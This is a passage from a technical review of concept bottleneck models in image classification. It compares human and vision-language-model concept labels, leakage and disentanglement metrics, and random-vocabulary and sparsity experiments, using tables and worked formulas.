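| Reference CBM | The dataset's own labels | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
| Naïve | LLaVA-Phi3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
| LaBo | CLIP | CLIP | CLIP |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | CLIP | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | CLIP | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |

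The reference CBM is an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on human labels for CelebA and CUB and on exact labels for Shapes3d. Debole and colleagues' "Naïve" baseline differs from it mainly in its labeller. The baseline uses LLaVA-Phi3, a small VLM that answers questions about images, to label each concept as present or absent, and counts unusable answers as "absent".

Debole and colleagues switched off Label-free CBM's filters so that no concept would drop out. They left out Discover-then-Name because it can't use a preset vocabulary. They trained each of the five models five times on each dataset, for a total of 75 runs.

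### How well the VLMs' labels match

Before looking at the trained models, Debole and colleagues compared the VLMs' labels with the reference labels. Precision is the share of a labeller's "present" labels that are right, and recall is the share of truly present concepts that it finds. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
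| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results are on Shapes3d, which has the simplest pictures. According to *Concepts Worth Having*, about 14% of its concept labels are positive, so random labels would have a precision of about 0.14. LLaVA-Phi3 did no better. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic scenes look too different from the images the VLMs learned from, and doubt that the VLMs lack concepts like "red" or "cube". CLIP's figures overstate how well it would work for a developer with no labels. CLIP produces scores, and Debole and colleagues used reference labels from part of the test set to choose the cutoff between "absent" and "present" for each concept.

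Some disagreement is unavoidable on CelebA because the vocabulary includes "attractive", "big nose" and "chubby". A VLM that labels these differently from the annotators isn't clearly wrong.

The VLMs' results on CUB are suspiciously good. The reference for these 112 attributes is normally the class-level labels, which conflict with the crowd workers' own labels in about 18% of cases. In two thirds of those conflicts, the worker marked an attribute that the class-level label lacks. If 20% of the class-level labels are positive, as *Concepts Worth Having* reports for CUB, the workers, who looked at the same photographs, would score a precision of about 0.54 and a recall of about 0.70. Grounding DINO scores far higher, at 0.97 and 0.90.

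A labeller can agree this closely with class-level labels if it has information about the species, and LLaVA-Phi3 did. In their 2025 preprint, Debole and colleagues told it the image's class before asking whether the concept was present. Grounding DINO may have had similar help. In the original VLG-CBM, the detector looks only for concepts on the list for the image's class. If the lists in this experiment came from CUB's class-level labels, the detector could hardly have marked a concept as present when those labels said it was absent. Debole and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Such lists would exclude much less on the other two datasets, which have only two classes each, and Grounding DINO's precision on those is 0.18 and 0.56.

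### Four measures of concept quality

For concept accuracy, Debole and colleagues use the AUC, averaged over the k concepts:

- concept AUC = (1/k) Σⱼ P(an image with concept j scores higher on unit j than an image without it)

Their second measure, LEAK, compares how well the predicted concepts and the reference labels predict the answer. They order the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the answer. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the model's values for the first ℓ concepts and another on the reference labels for the same concepts. They then compare the F1 scores:

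- gap(ℓ) = F1 from predicted concepts − F1 from reference labels
- LEAK = (1/(k·Z)) Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0), where Z = 1 − the average F1 from reference labels

In a hypothetical example with three concepts, a classifier given one, two and then all three concepts has F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with the reference labels, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 with the predicted values. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.05. The negative gap counts as zero, so the average gap is 0.133. Z is 1 minus the mean reference score, or 1 − 0.667 = 0.333, so LEAK is 0.133 / 0.333 = 0.4.

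Debole and colleagues checked the measure on 16 simulated concepts, four of which determined the answer. Adding noise to the concepts gave a LEAK of 0.001. Replacing them with noisy copies of the answer gave 0.58 to 0.96, depending on the amount of noise. Mixing the concepts with one another gave about 0.6, so a high LEAK can come from mixed concepts as well as from hidden information about the answer.

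The third measure, disentanglement, assesses whether each unit represents only one concept. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns to predict each reference concept from all the model's units. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of unit i for predicting concept j:

- Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₗ Rᵢₗ
- Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ logₖ Pᵢⱼ

The model's score is the average of Dᵢ weighted by each unit's importance. A unit that helps predict only one concept scores 1, and one that is equally useful for all k concepts scores 0. With 42 concepts, a unit spread evenly over two of them scores 0.81, and one spread evenly over 15 scores 0.28.

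Some concepts naturally occur together, such as make-up and lipstick. The oracle impurity score allows for this by training a second set of forests to predict the reference concepts from the reference labels themselves, which gives importances R*ᵢⱼ:

- oracle impurity score = (2/k) Σᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ − R*ᵢⱼ)²

The score is 0 if the model's units relate to the concepts exactly as the true labels do, and higher values are worse.

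### Good answers from poor concepts

| Dataset and model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3d** | | | | | |
| Reference CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
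| **CelebA** | | | | | |
| Reference CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| **CUB** | | | | | |
| Reference CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
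| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The reference CBM has the best concept AUC, disentanglement and impurity score on every dataset, but its task score is often no better than those of the VLM-supervised models. On CUB, Label-free CBM's task score is only 0.01 below the reference CBM's, although its concepts are far worse. On CelebA, the reference CBM ties for the lowest task score.

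On Shapes3d, Label-free CBM detects the red pill with an F1 score of 0.96, although its units don't represent what their names suggest. Its "green object" unit, for example, also varies with green and lime walls and floors. The linear predictor can combine 42 such values into a good answer, but the explanation would mislead readers about what the model had detected.

The VLM-supervised models mostly did worse on CUB than in their original papers, which used larger vocabularies written by language models. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets more information about the answer through the bottleneck. They attribute LaBo's especially low score to its encoder not being trained on CUB. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original LaBo's encoder wasn't trained on CUB either, and it reached 81.9% accuracy there with a larger version of CLIP and 10,000 phrases.

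### Concept scores below chance

Many of the concept AUCs in the table are below 0.5. Taken literally, these figures mean that LaBo recognises concepts in Shapes3d less well than random guessing would. In May 2026, *Concepts Worth Having*, by some of the same researchers, reported new figures for four of the models. Each cell gives the journal's concept AUC and then the new one.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
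|---|---|---|---|
| Reference CBM | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.31 / 0.72 | 0.38 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.31 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.25 / 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0.32 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.91 |

The models seem not to have changed much between the two papers, since their task scores differ by at most 0.03 and their disentanglement scores by at most 0.01. The difference in AUC therefore probably comes from how the researchers calculated it, but neither paper explains the difference.

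The journal's figures may be areas under a precision-recall curve, although the paper describes them as areas under the ROC curve. Random guessing would then score the share of positive labels instead of 0.5. *Concepts Worth Having* gives these shares as 14% for Shapes3d, 22% for CelebA and 20% for CUB. All the journal's figures are above these values, as expected if the models learned something, but the published descriptions don't confirm this explanation.

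The gap is smaller in the new figures, but it remains. On Shapes3d and CelebA, the VLM-supervised models recognise concepts better than chance but much worse than the reference CBM. On CUB, VLG-CBM comes close to the reference CBM, while Label-free CBM is still slightly below chance.

*Concepts Worth Having* also includes a test in which specialists supplied the labels. Its fourth dataset contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions, and the concepts are seven types of lesion. The reference CBM had a concept AUC of 0.91, while the three VLM-supervised models scored between 0.50 and 0.57.

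Better labels did not make the models' confidence more reliable, however. The same paper measured calibration error, which is low when a concept predicted with 80% confidence is present about 80% of the time. Across the four datasets, the error ranged from 0.32 to 0.41 for the reference CBM, 0.14 to 0.40 for Label-free CBM, and 0.23 to 0.42 for VLG-CBM. Only LaBo was consistently worse, at 0.77 to 0.89.

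### Leakage with either labeller

The evidence on leakage doesn't favour human labels as clearly. The reference CBM leaks on all three datasets. Its LEAK is about the same as LaBo's on CelebA and the highest of the five models on CUB. Debole and colleagues found that most of its leakage on CelebA came from the concepts "big lips" and "bald".

The highest value is 0.99, for Naïve on CelebA, which means that classifiers could predict gender almost perfectly from Naïve's values for the concepts least related to gender. This may be because the prompt given to LLaVA-Phi3 included the image's class, which on CelebA is the person's gender. The class can then influence every answer the VLM gives, and a model trained on those answers learns to reproduce that influence. Naïve's own task score was only 0.95, lower than those classifiers must have achieved, and Debole and colleagues do not explain the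 difference.

Low LEAK values should also be read with caution. Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor answers will have small or negative gaps, which count as little or no leakage under LEAK. This applies to LaBo on CUB and to VLG-CBM on Shapes3d. Values on CUB can also be low because a complete set of class-level labels identifies the species, so predicted concepts can hardly do better once the classifier has received most of those labels.

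This also affects how to read the correlations between the measures. Over all 75 runs, Debole and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between task score and LEAK. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the runs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They conclude that leaked information can improve the answers of all the models they tested. That is plausible, but LEAK depends partly on task accuracy by construction. Pooling the datasets also raises the correlation, because all the models have high task scores and substantial leakage on CelebA, and lower values of both on CUB.

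Debole and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between task score and LEAK on CUB, but they found no such link on the other two datasets. Their average results for CUB don't suggest such a strong link. Label-free CBM has the second-highest task score but ties for the lowest LEAK, and the rank correlation between the two measures, using the five models' rounded averages, is only about 0.5.

Models that recognise the concepts better also keep them more separate. Concept AUC has a correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with the impurity score. The statement in the paper's abstract that concept accuracy and quality "are not strongly correlated" is true only of leakage. Task score is a poor guide to both concept accuracy and separation, since its correlation with concept AUC is positive on Shapes3d and negative on CelebA.

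### What else differs between the models

The models share a fixed vocabulary but still differ in other ways. On Shapes3d and CelebA, the reference CBM uses a ResNet-18 and retrains part of it, while Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM keep CLIP's encoder frozen and train only the layers that follow. Some of the reference CBM's advantage may therefore come from adapting its encoder to the concepts.

The reference CBM and Naïve share an encoder and training settings, so comparing them avoids most of this problem, although Debole and colleagues' appendix lists different methods for fitting the two models' linear predictors. When LLaVA-Phi3's labels replaced the datasets' own, disentanglement fell from 0.99 to 0.20 on Shapes3d, from 0.74 to 0.39 on CelebA and from 0.75 to 0.27 on CUB. The task score fell sharply on Shapes3d, fell by 0.03 on CUB and did not change on CelebA. This comparison is the study's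 best evidence that the labeller affects what the concept units represent.

On CUB, the shared encoder had already learned to recognise the 200 species. In the reference CBM and Naïve, the concept layer receives only the encoder's 200 outputs, one for each species. The reference CBM can therefore reproduce the class-level labels and reach its high concept AUC without locating a wing or a beak.

The VLMs are also old or small by current standards. CLIP dates from 2021, and Debole and colleagues chose LLaVA-Phi3 as a compromise between performance and efficiency. They expected larger VLMs to label better but left them for later work because of the cost.

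### CLIP's response to missing parts

CLIP supplies the concept scores for many of these models, so it matters whether a high score means the concept is in the picture. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this with parts such as a bird's tail. They compared images that show the part, images of the same class that don't show it, and images of another class that lacks it. They used CUB, ImageNet and MonumAI, a collection of photographs of monuments with parts such as arches and domes.

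| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The first three columns of figures are average CLIP scores. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which a group of images without the part had a higher average score than a group with it. The score for a part hardly depends on whether the part is visible, but it drops when the class changes. CLIP seems to respond more to things that usually have the part than to the part itself. For individual images, the AUC of CLIP's score was 0.55 on MonumAI, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.49 on CUB, so it was no better than guessing on the last two.

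Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that images with a missing part are more often close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. The test therefore makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. The test is also harder than many concepts require, since telling a yellow bird from a black one doesn't depend on finding a particular part. But CBMs often use part names in their explanations, and a user would expect "tail" to mean a tail is visible.

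Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to remove the influence of context. CLIP's image encoder has many attention heads, which combine information from different regions of an image. They gave more weight to heads whose activity overlapped with outlines of the concept, so the method requires images with outlined parts. This raised the AUC only slightly, to 0.59 on MonumAI, 0.60 on ImageNet and 0.53 on CUB. The CBMs built on the new scores lost less than one percentage point of task accuracy.

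### Random and systematic mistakes

Two labellers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that add a concept layer to a frozen network. They call the layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as any layer of its kind can, and they derived a condition for faithfulness in linear concept layers.

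Training on a VLM's labels stops when the model's remaining errors, measured against those labels, are uncorrelated with the network's features. If they were correlated, a change in the weights could still reduce them. The same weights are also the best ones for the true labels only if, for every concept and every feature,

- the average over images of (VLM label − true label) × feature = 0

Perfect labels satisfy this condition, and so do labels whose errors are unrelated to anything the network detects. A VLM that labels every image containing water as "boat" would violate it. The network has features for water, and the errors correlate with them, so the "boat" unit learns to detect water.

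Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a set of synthetic pictures of simple objects such as a red striped square. The true concepts are known, and the task has 36 classes. They measured task accuracy with each model's learned predictor and with an ideal predictor that applies the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

| Concept labels used in training | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, ideal predictor |
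|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All the learned predictors solve the task almost perfectly because they adapt to whatever the concept units represent. The ideal predictor uses each unit as a measure of the concept it is named after, and with Grounding DINO's labels it barely beats random guessing. The 85% concept accuracy in that row is misleading because Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, and these misses lower accuracy only slightly if each picture shows only a few concepts.

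Random errors did little harm. When a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, images with a concept are still labelled "present" three times out of four, and images without it only one time in four. With enough examples, a model learns scores that are closer to the middle but still on the right side of the cutoff. Random errors did much more harm in Park and colleagues' experiments on CUB, which has many rare concepts and far fewer photographs for each concept, so the errors are less likely to average out.

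Accurate labels can also produce a poor concept layer if the labelled images look very different from the task's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a layer on such images, and it recognised 98% of concepts in images like its training examples but only 77% in the task's own images. The ideal predictor's accuracy fell to 21%. Post-hoc CBM runs this risk when it borrows human-labelled examples from another dataset. Developers can estimate the risk without concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The borrowed concepts are likely to be less reliable the more easily the classifier does this.

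Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly errors in VLM labels correlate with the network's features. Grounding DINO did slightly better on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet the ideal predictor did far worse with Grounding DINO's labels than with those from CLIP or DINOv3, so the average correlation is a poor way to choose between labellers. Calculating it also requires the true concept labels, which developers who rely on a VLM usually lack.

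DINOv3, released in 2025, is the newest labeller in these comparisons. Schmalwasser and colleagues mention asking larger VLMs direct questions as an alternative, citing Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5, but their main experiments don't include either model. De Santis and colleagues used a large VLM, GPT-4.1, but tested whether a model could learn its labels, not whether people agreed with them. The gap between human and machine labels was therefore measured with labellers much weaker than the best current VLMs, and it may be smaller with those VLMs.

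## Meaningless concepts and very large vocabularies

Accurate labels matter only if a model uses the meanings of its concepts. Researchers can test this by replacing the concept vocabulary with irrelevant words or random strings of letters and retraining the model. If accuracy falls, the model depended on something in the original vocabulary, but otherwise its accuracy is no evidence that the concepts matter. Accuracy often barely falls in models with large vocabularies.

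### Random words in place of descriptions

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on eight image datasets. They asked GPT-3 for the visual features of each class, scored the phrases with CLIP and trained a linear classifier on the scores. For comparison, they made meaningless phrases of one to five random English words.

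| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 phrases | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Flowers | 3.3% | 28.9% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Food | 7.8% | 16.2% | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| Pets | 14.3% | 28.1% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| Cars | 5.1% | 13.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
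| ImageNet animals | 3.8% | 8.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The long vocabularies contain 512 phrases, except for flowers, food and pets, where they contain as many as GPT-3 produced. With only four phrases, GPT-3's phrases did better than random ones on every dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points. With the long vocabularies, they led by at most 3 points, and on food the random phrases did slightly better.

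On CUB, halving the number of random phrases to 256 did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply at 64. Yan and colleagues also tried a vocabulary of near-synonyms that combined colours with the word "wings". It did worse than random phrases when the list was long and better when it was short.

They suggest a geometric explanation. The version of CLIP they used represents each image as an embedding of 512 numbers. The embeddings of random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so measuring an image against 512 of them preserves almost everything in its embedding. Phrases about wings all point in similar directions, so even a long list of them leaves much of the embedding unmeasured.

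### How the concept layer cancels out

The effect is easiest to see in models that compute concept values with a single linear layer, as many VLM-CBMs do. Let f(x) be the list of d features that the image encoder produces. The concept layer multiplies it by a matrix W_c with one row for each of the k concepts, and the classifier multiplies the result by W_F. Leaving out constant offsets, the class scores are

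- W_F · (W_c · f(x)) = (W_F · W_c) · f(x) = W · f(x)

Together, the two steps form a single linear map from features to classes, as a linear probe does. The CBM is identical to a probe with weights W_P when W_F · W_c = W_P. Such a W_F always exists if W_c has d linearly independent rows, because some matrix W_c⁺ then reverses the concept layer: W_c⁺ · W_c · f(x) = f(x). Setting W_F = W_P · W_c⁺ gives the same outputs as the probe, whatever the concepts are called.

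Suppose an encoder has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a probe scores a class as 3x₁ − x₂. Two meaningless concepts have the values a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. A classifier that computes a + 2b gets x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁ − 2x₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, the same score as the probe.

The ResNet-18 used for CUB has 512 features, so the classifier needs 512 independent concepts to recover them all. A vocabulary of 2,500 random strings has almost five times that many concepts, but 512 of them may not be independent. A VLM's similarity score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its image embedding, so a VLM with a 256-number embedding could supply at most 256 independent scores, however long the vocabulary.

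Shorter vocabularies can still come close. Srivastava and colleagues proved a bound for a concept layer with random weights that nobody has trained. Let w be the probe's weights for one class and λ the largest variance of the features in any direction. The average squared error E(k) of the best approximation to the probe's score from k random concepts satisfies

- E(k) ≤ λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² when k is less than d
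- E(k) = 0 when k is at least d

With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce it to zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that fewer than 512 can be enough, because if the features vary in only m directions, m random concepts can recover them. In their tests on CIFAR-100, CBMs with vocabularies from an annotated image collection, ConceptNet or GPT-3 did only slightly better than CBMs with the same number of random directions.

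Human-labelled vocabularies are usually shorter, which gives some protection, but with CUB's 112 attributes and 512 features, the bound is still at 78% of its maximum. Independent training protects a model more directly because it trains the classifier on the concept labels, so the classifier cannot learn to reverse the encoder's scores.

A sparse classifier also limits the effect. In the example with two features, the classifier needed both a and b. With only one of them, it could produce multiples of x₁ + x₂ or of x₁ − x₂, but not 3x₁ − x₂. Reversing a layer of 512 random concepts generally requires a weight on nearly all of them for every class, so a classifier limited to five weights per class can only approximate the reversal.

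### Roman law as a vocabulary for photographs

Tapli and colleagues tested vocabularies that were clearly irrelevant to the images, which came from ImageNet100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. One vocabulary contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "ecclesiastical". Another contained 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw". SAIL, a VLM that compares images with text as CLIP does, scored every entry against every image. With a linear concept layer, both vocabularies gave over 85% accuracy.

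They then made the concept layer non-linear by splitting it into two linear steps and putting a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between them. Accuracy with random strings was now about 25 points lower than with GPT-3's concepts, and it varied more between training runs. The change also made the model with GPT-3's concepts less accurate. Tapli and colleagues recovered part of that loss through distillation, in which the final classifier also learns to imitate a linear probe.

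| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Non-linear | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Linear probe, no concepts | 91.3% | – |

On Places365, a dataset of scenes, distillation raised the non-linear model's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the probe's 47.3%.

The non-linear layer makes accuracy depend on the vocabulary, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses what the concepts mean. With random strings as concepts, accuracy falls 25 points from 85.5% but is still about 60%, in a task where guessing would give 1%. The ReLU comes before the concept values, and the path from those values to the classes is still linear. With enough concepts, the classifier can recover the ReLU's outputs and use them to predict the class. Training shapes these outputs to predict the concept scores, which probably explains why a meaningless vocabulary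 makes them less useful.

Applying a non-linear function to the concept values isn't guaranteed to solve the problem either. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a flexible enough classifier can undo any invertible function, such as tanh, and recover the original features. Their proof doesn't cover ReLU, which has no inverse. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distillation may also add leakage.

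### Testing a vocabulary before training

Tapli and colleagues tested whether their entropy measure, which is low when a few concepts stand out, distinguishes these vocabularies before training. They calculated it from each image's 100 highest concept scores, using natural logarithms, so the maximum is 4.61. The relevant vocabulary was GPT-3's for ImageNet100 and Places365, and the human-annotated attributes for CUB.

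| Dataset | VLM | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.66 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| CUB | SAIL | 4.31 | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| Places365 | SAIL | 3.08 | 4.51 | 4.57 |
| ImageNet100 | CLIP | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.56 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.46 | 4.42 | 4.54 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.48 | 4.47 | 4.56 |

With SAIL, the measure separates relevant from irrelevant vocabularies, though only narrowly on CUB. With CLIP, it doesn't, and a Roman law vocabulary appears slightly more suitable for bird photographs than a list of bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues warn that no single threshold works for every VLM, but they describe the separation as consistent across VLMs, which these figures contradict. Because so many CBMs get their scores from CLIP, developers would most often want to use the test with CLIP, where it is least reliable.

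They also used the measure to clean up a vocabulary that was three quarters CUB attributes and one quarter random strings. They report that random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts removed using entropy and 13.7% of those removed blindly. Blind removal should have given about 25%, so the published percentages may measure something else.

### Limiting each decision to a few concepts

Because a sparse classifier has less room to reverse the concept layer, Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC). This is the average number of non-zero weights per class. For C classes and k concepts,

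- NEC = (1/C) × the number of non-zero entries in W_F

A model whose three classes use 4, 5 and 6 concepts has an NEC of 5. To reach a target NEC, Srivastava and colleagues start with a penalty on large weights that makes the classifier as sparse as possible. They gradually relax the penalty until the NEC is close to the target, then delete the smallest weights to match the target exactly.

Showing users only the five most important concepts of a denser model isn't equivalent to training a model to use about five per species. For one bird photograph, LaBo's top five phrases each contributed 0.02 to the species score, while all the others together contributed 41.25. The top five therefore made up about 0.2% of the total. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species, 81% of LaBo's predictions on CUB changed, as did 49% of Label-free CBM's. Only 0.1%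 changed for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random layer has 512 to 4,096 concepts with random weights.

| Dataset | Image encoder | Random layer | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 44.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
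| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | – | 73.2% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | – | 75.8% |

With CLIP as the encoder, accuracy under the limit separates meaningful vocabularies from random ones much better than unrestricted accuracy does. It fails to do so in the last row, where random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points even though each species could use only five of them. The ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise the 200 species, so its features probably separate them well enough that five random combinations often suffice. A high score at a low NEC therefore doesn't prove that the concepts mean anything.

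NEC also penalises tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, even if pictures of one class vary a lot. De Santis and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's pineapples, which may be peeled or growing in a field. They propose instead counting the concepts that contribute to each decision. A concept's contribution is its value times its weight, ignoring the sign. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up at least 95% of the total, averaged over images and classes. If the contributions to a class are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two largest make up 90% of the total and the three largest make up 96%, so the count is 3.

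De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM needs few concepts when its detector looks for each one only in the classes that list it. On CUB, the model nearly matched the black-box network at an NCC of 1.5, whether it used real concepts or random words.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both vocabularies, and real concepts did slightly better than random words at low NCC. In their own model, real concepts did clearly better than random words with three to five contributing concepts but had no advantage with ten. They conclude that limiting the number of concepts doesn't eliminate leakage.

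The result for VLG-CBM is also relevant to human labels. A random list of 112 yes-or-no values per species would identify the species just as well as CUB's class-level labels do, so high accuracy with those labels is no better evidence that the concepts matter.

### What a longer vocabulary buys

A long vocabulary is more likely to include whatever distinguishes two similar classes. Most of the VLM-supervised models that Debole and colleagues tested lost accuracy on CUB when restricted to its human vocabulary. But the gain from each additional concept shrinks quickly. When Yan and colleagues used their method to choose the most useful of GPT-3's phrases, accuracy on CUB rose from 31.7% with 8 phrases to 48.6% with 16, 60.3% with 32 and 64.1% with 400.

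A better image encoder raised accuracy more than a longer list of phrases did. With Yan and colleagues' 32 phrases, accuracy rose from 60.3% with a small version of CLIP to 75.0% with an intermediate version and 82.6% with a large one. LaBo reached 81.9% with 10,000 phrases and the intermediate version. The two methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that using over 300 times as many phrases added at most about seven percentage points.

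Yan and colleagues also compared their phrases with CUB's full set of 312 human attributes. A classifier given the crowd workers' yes-or-no labels identified 47.4% of the birds. Accuracy was 52.6% with CLIP scores for the same attributes and 65.2% with scores for 312 of GPT-3's phrases. They conclude that GPT-3's attributes significantly outperform human designs, but their 512 random phrases reached 64.8%, so most of the advantage over the human labels could come from CLIP's continuous scores rather than from better descriptions of birds.

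Long lists also allow new concepts to be discovered. De Santis and colleagues derived 2,648 concepts from what a network had learned about ImageNet. Their model needs few of these at a time. Its accuracy was 72.2% under a tighter limit on the number of contributing concepts, and averaged only 73.6% over looser limits of up to 30. Label-free CBM gained more, rising from 62.2% to 69.1%.

### What it costs

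Many entries in a large vocabulary duplicate one another. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) grouped a large vocabulary of web concepts by meaning into only 120 clusters, with a median of about 110 entries each. The 25 most active concepts for a class typically came from 16 different clusters. Without a component that adjusts each concept's contribution, they came from only 9.

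Other entries describe things a photograph can't show. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models suggested "warm to the touch", as well as "medical report", which doesn't appear in the images. In Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, LaBo's explanation for one yellow-headed bird included the phrase "yellow head is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom". CLIP still scores such phrases, and the classifier can use the scores. Tapli and colleagues object to removing all non-visual concepts, arguing that context and abstract relations are often critical for understanding a scene. They consider VLG-CBM's inability to capture these a limitation.

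Explanations can also rely on concepts that are absent from the image. Of the five concepts that contributed most to each decision on CUB, 23% were negative for Label-free CBM, such as "NOT a black bib with white stripes", compared with 0.6% for VLG-CBM. Such statements are true of most birds, so they give a user little reason to accept the answer.

### Shortening the list

The simplest methods, such as Label-free CBM, filter the concept text before training. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also removes class names and near-duplicates, but such filters don't identify which remaining concepts are needed for the task.

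Yan and colleagues use the class labels to choose phrases from GPT-3's list. They first train a classifier with a small number of learned directions in CLIP's embedding space, penalising directions unlike those of real phrases. They then replace each direction with the closest unused phrase. On CUB, 32 phrases chosen this way gave 60.3% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for phrases sampled evenly from the list and 32.8% for phrases chosen by clustering.

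For short lists, the content of the phrases matters. With eight phrases, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 19.6% when Yan and colleagues asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features instead of useful ones. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern after ranking concepts by average activation. On CUB, the top 50 of 370 concepts gave 27.7 points more accuracy than 50 chosen at random. On ImageNet, the advantage was 4.6 points with 500 concepts and 2.9 with 1,000.

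A short vocabulary can still produce long explanations. Yan and colleagues' classifier gives every class a weight for every concept, so all 32 phrases affect every decision. To bring the classifier down to an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues had to cut the vocabulary to five concepts shared by all 200 species, and accuracy on CUB fell to 3.6%.

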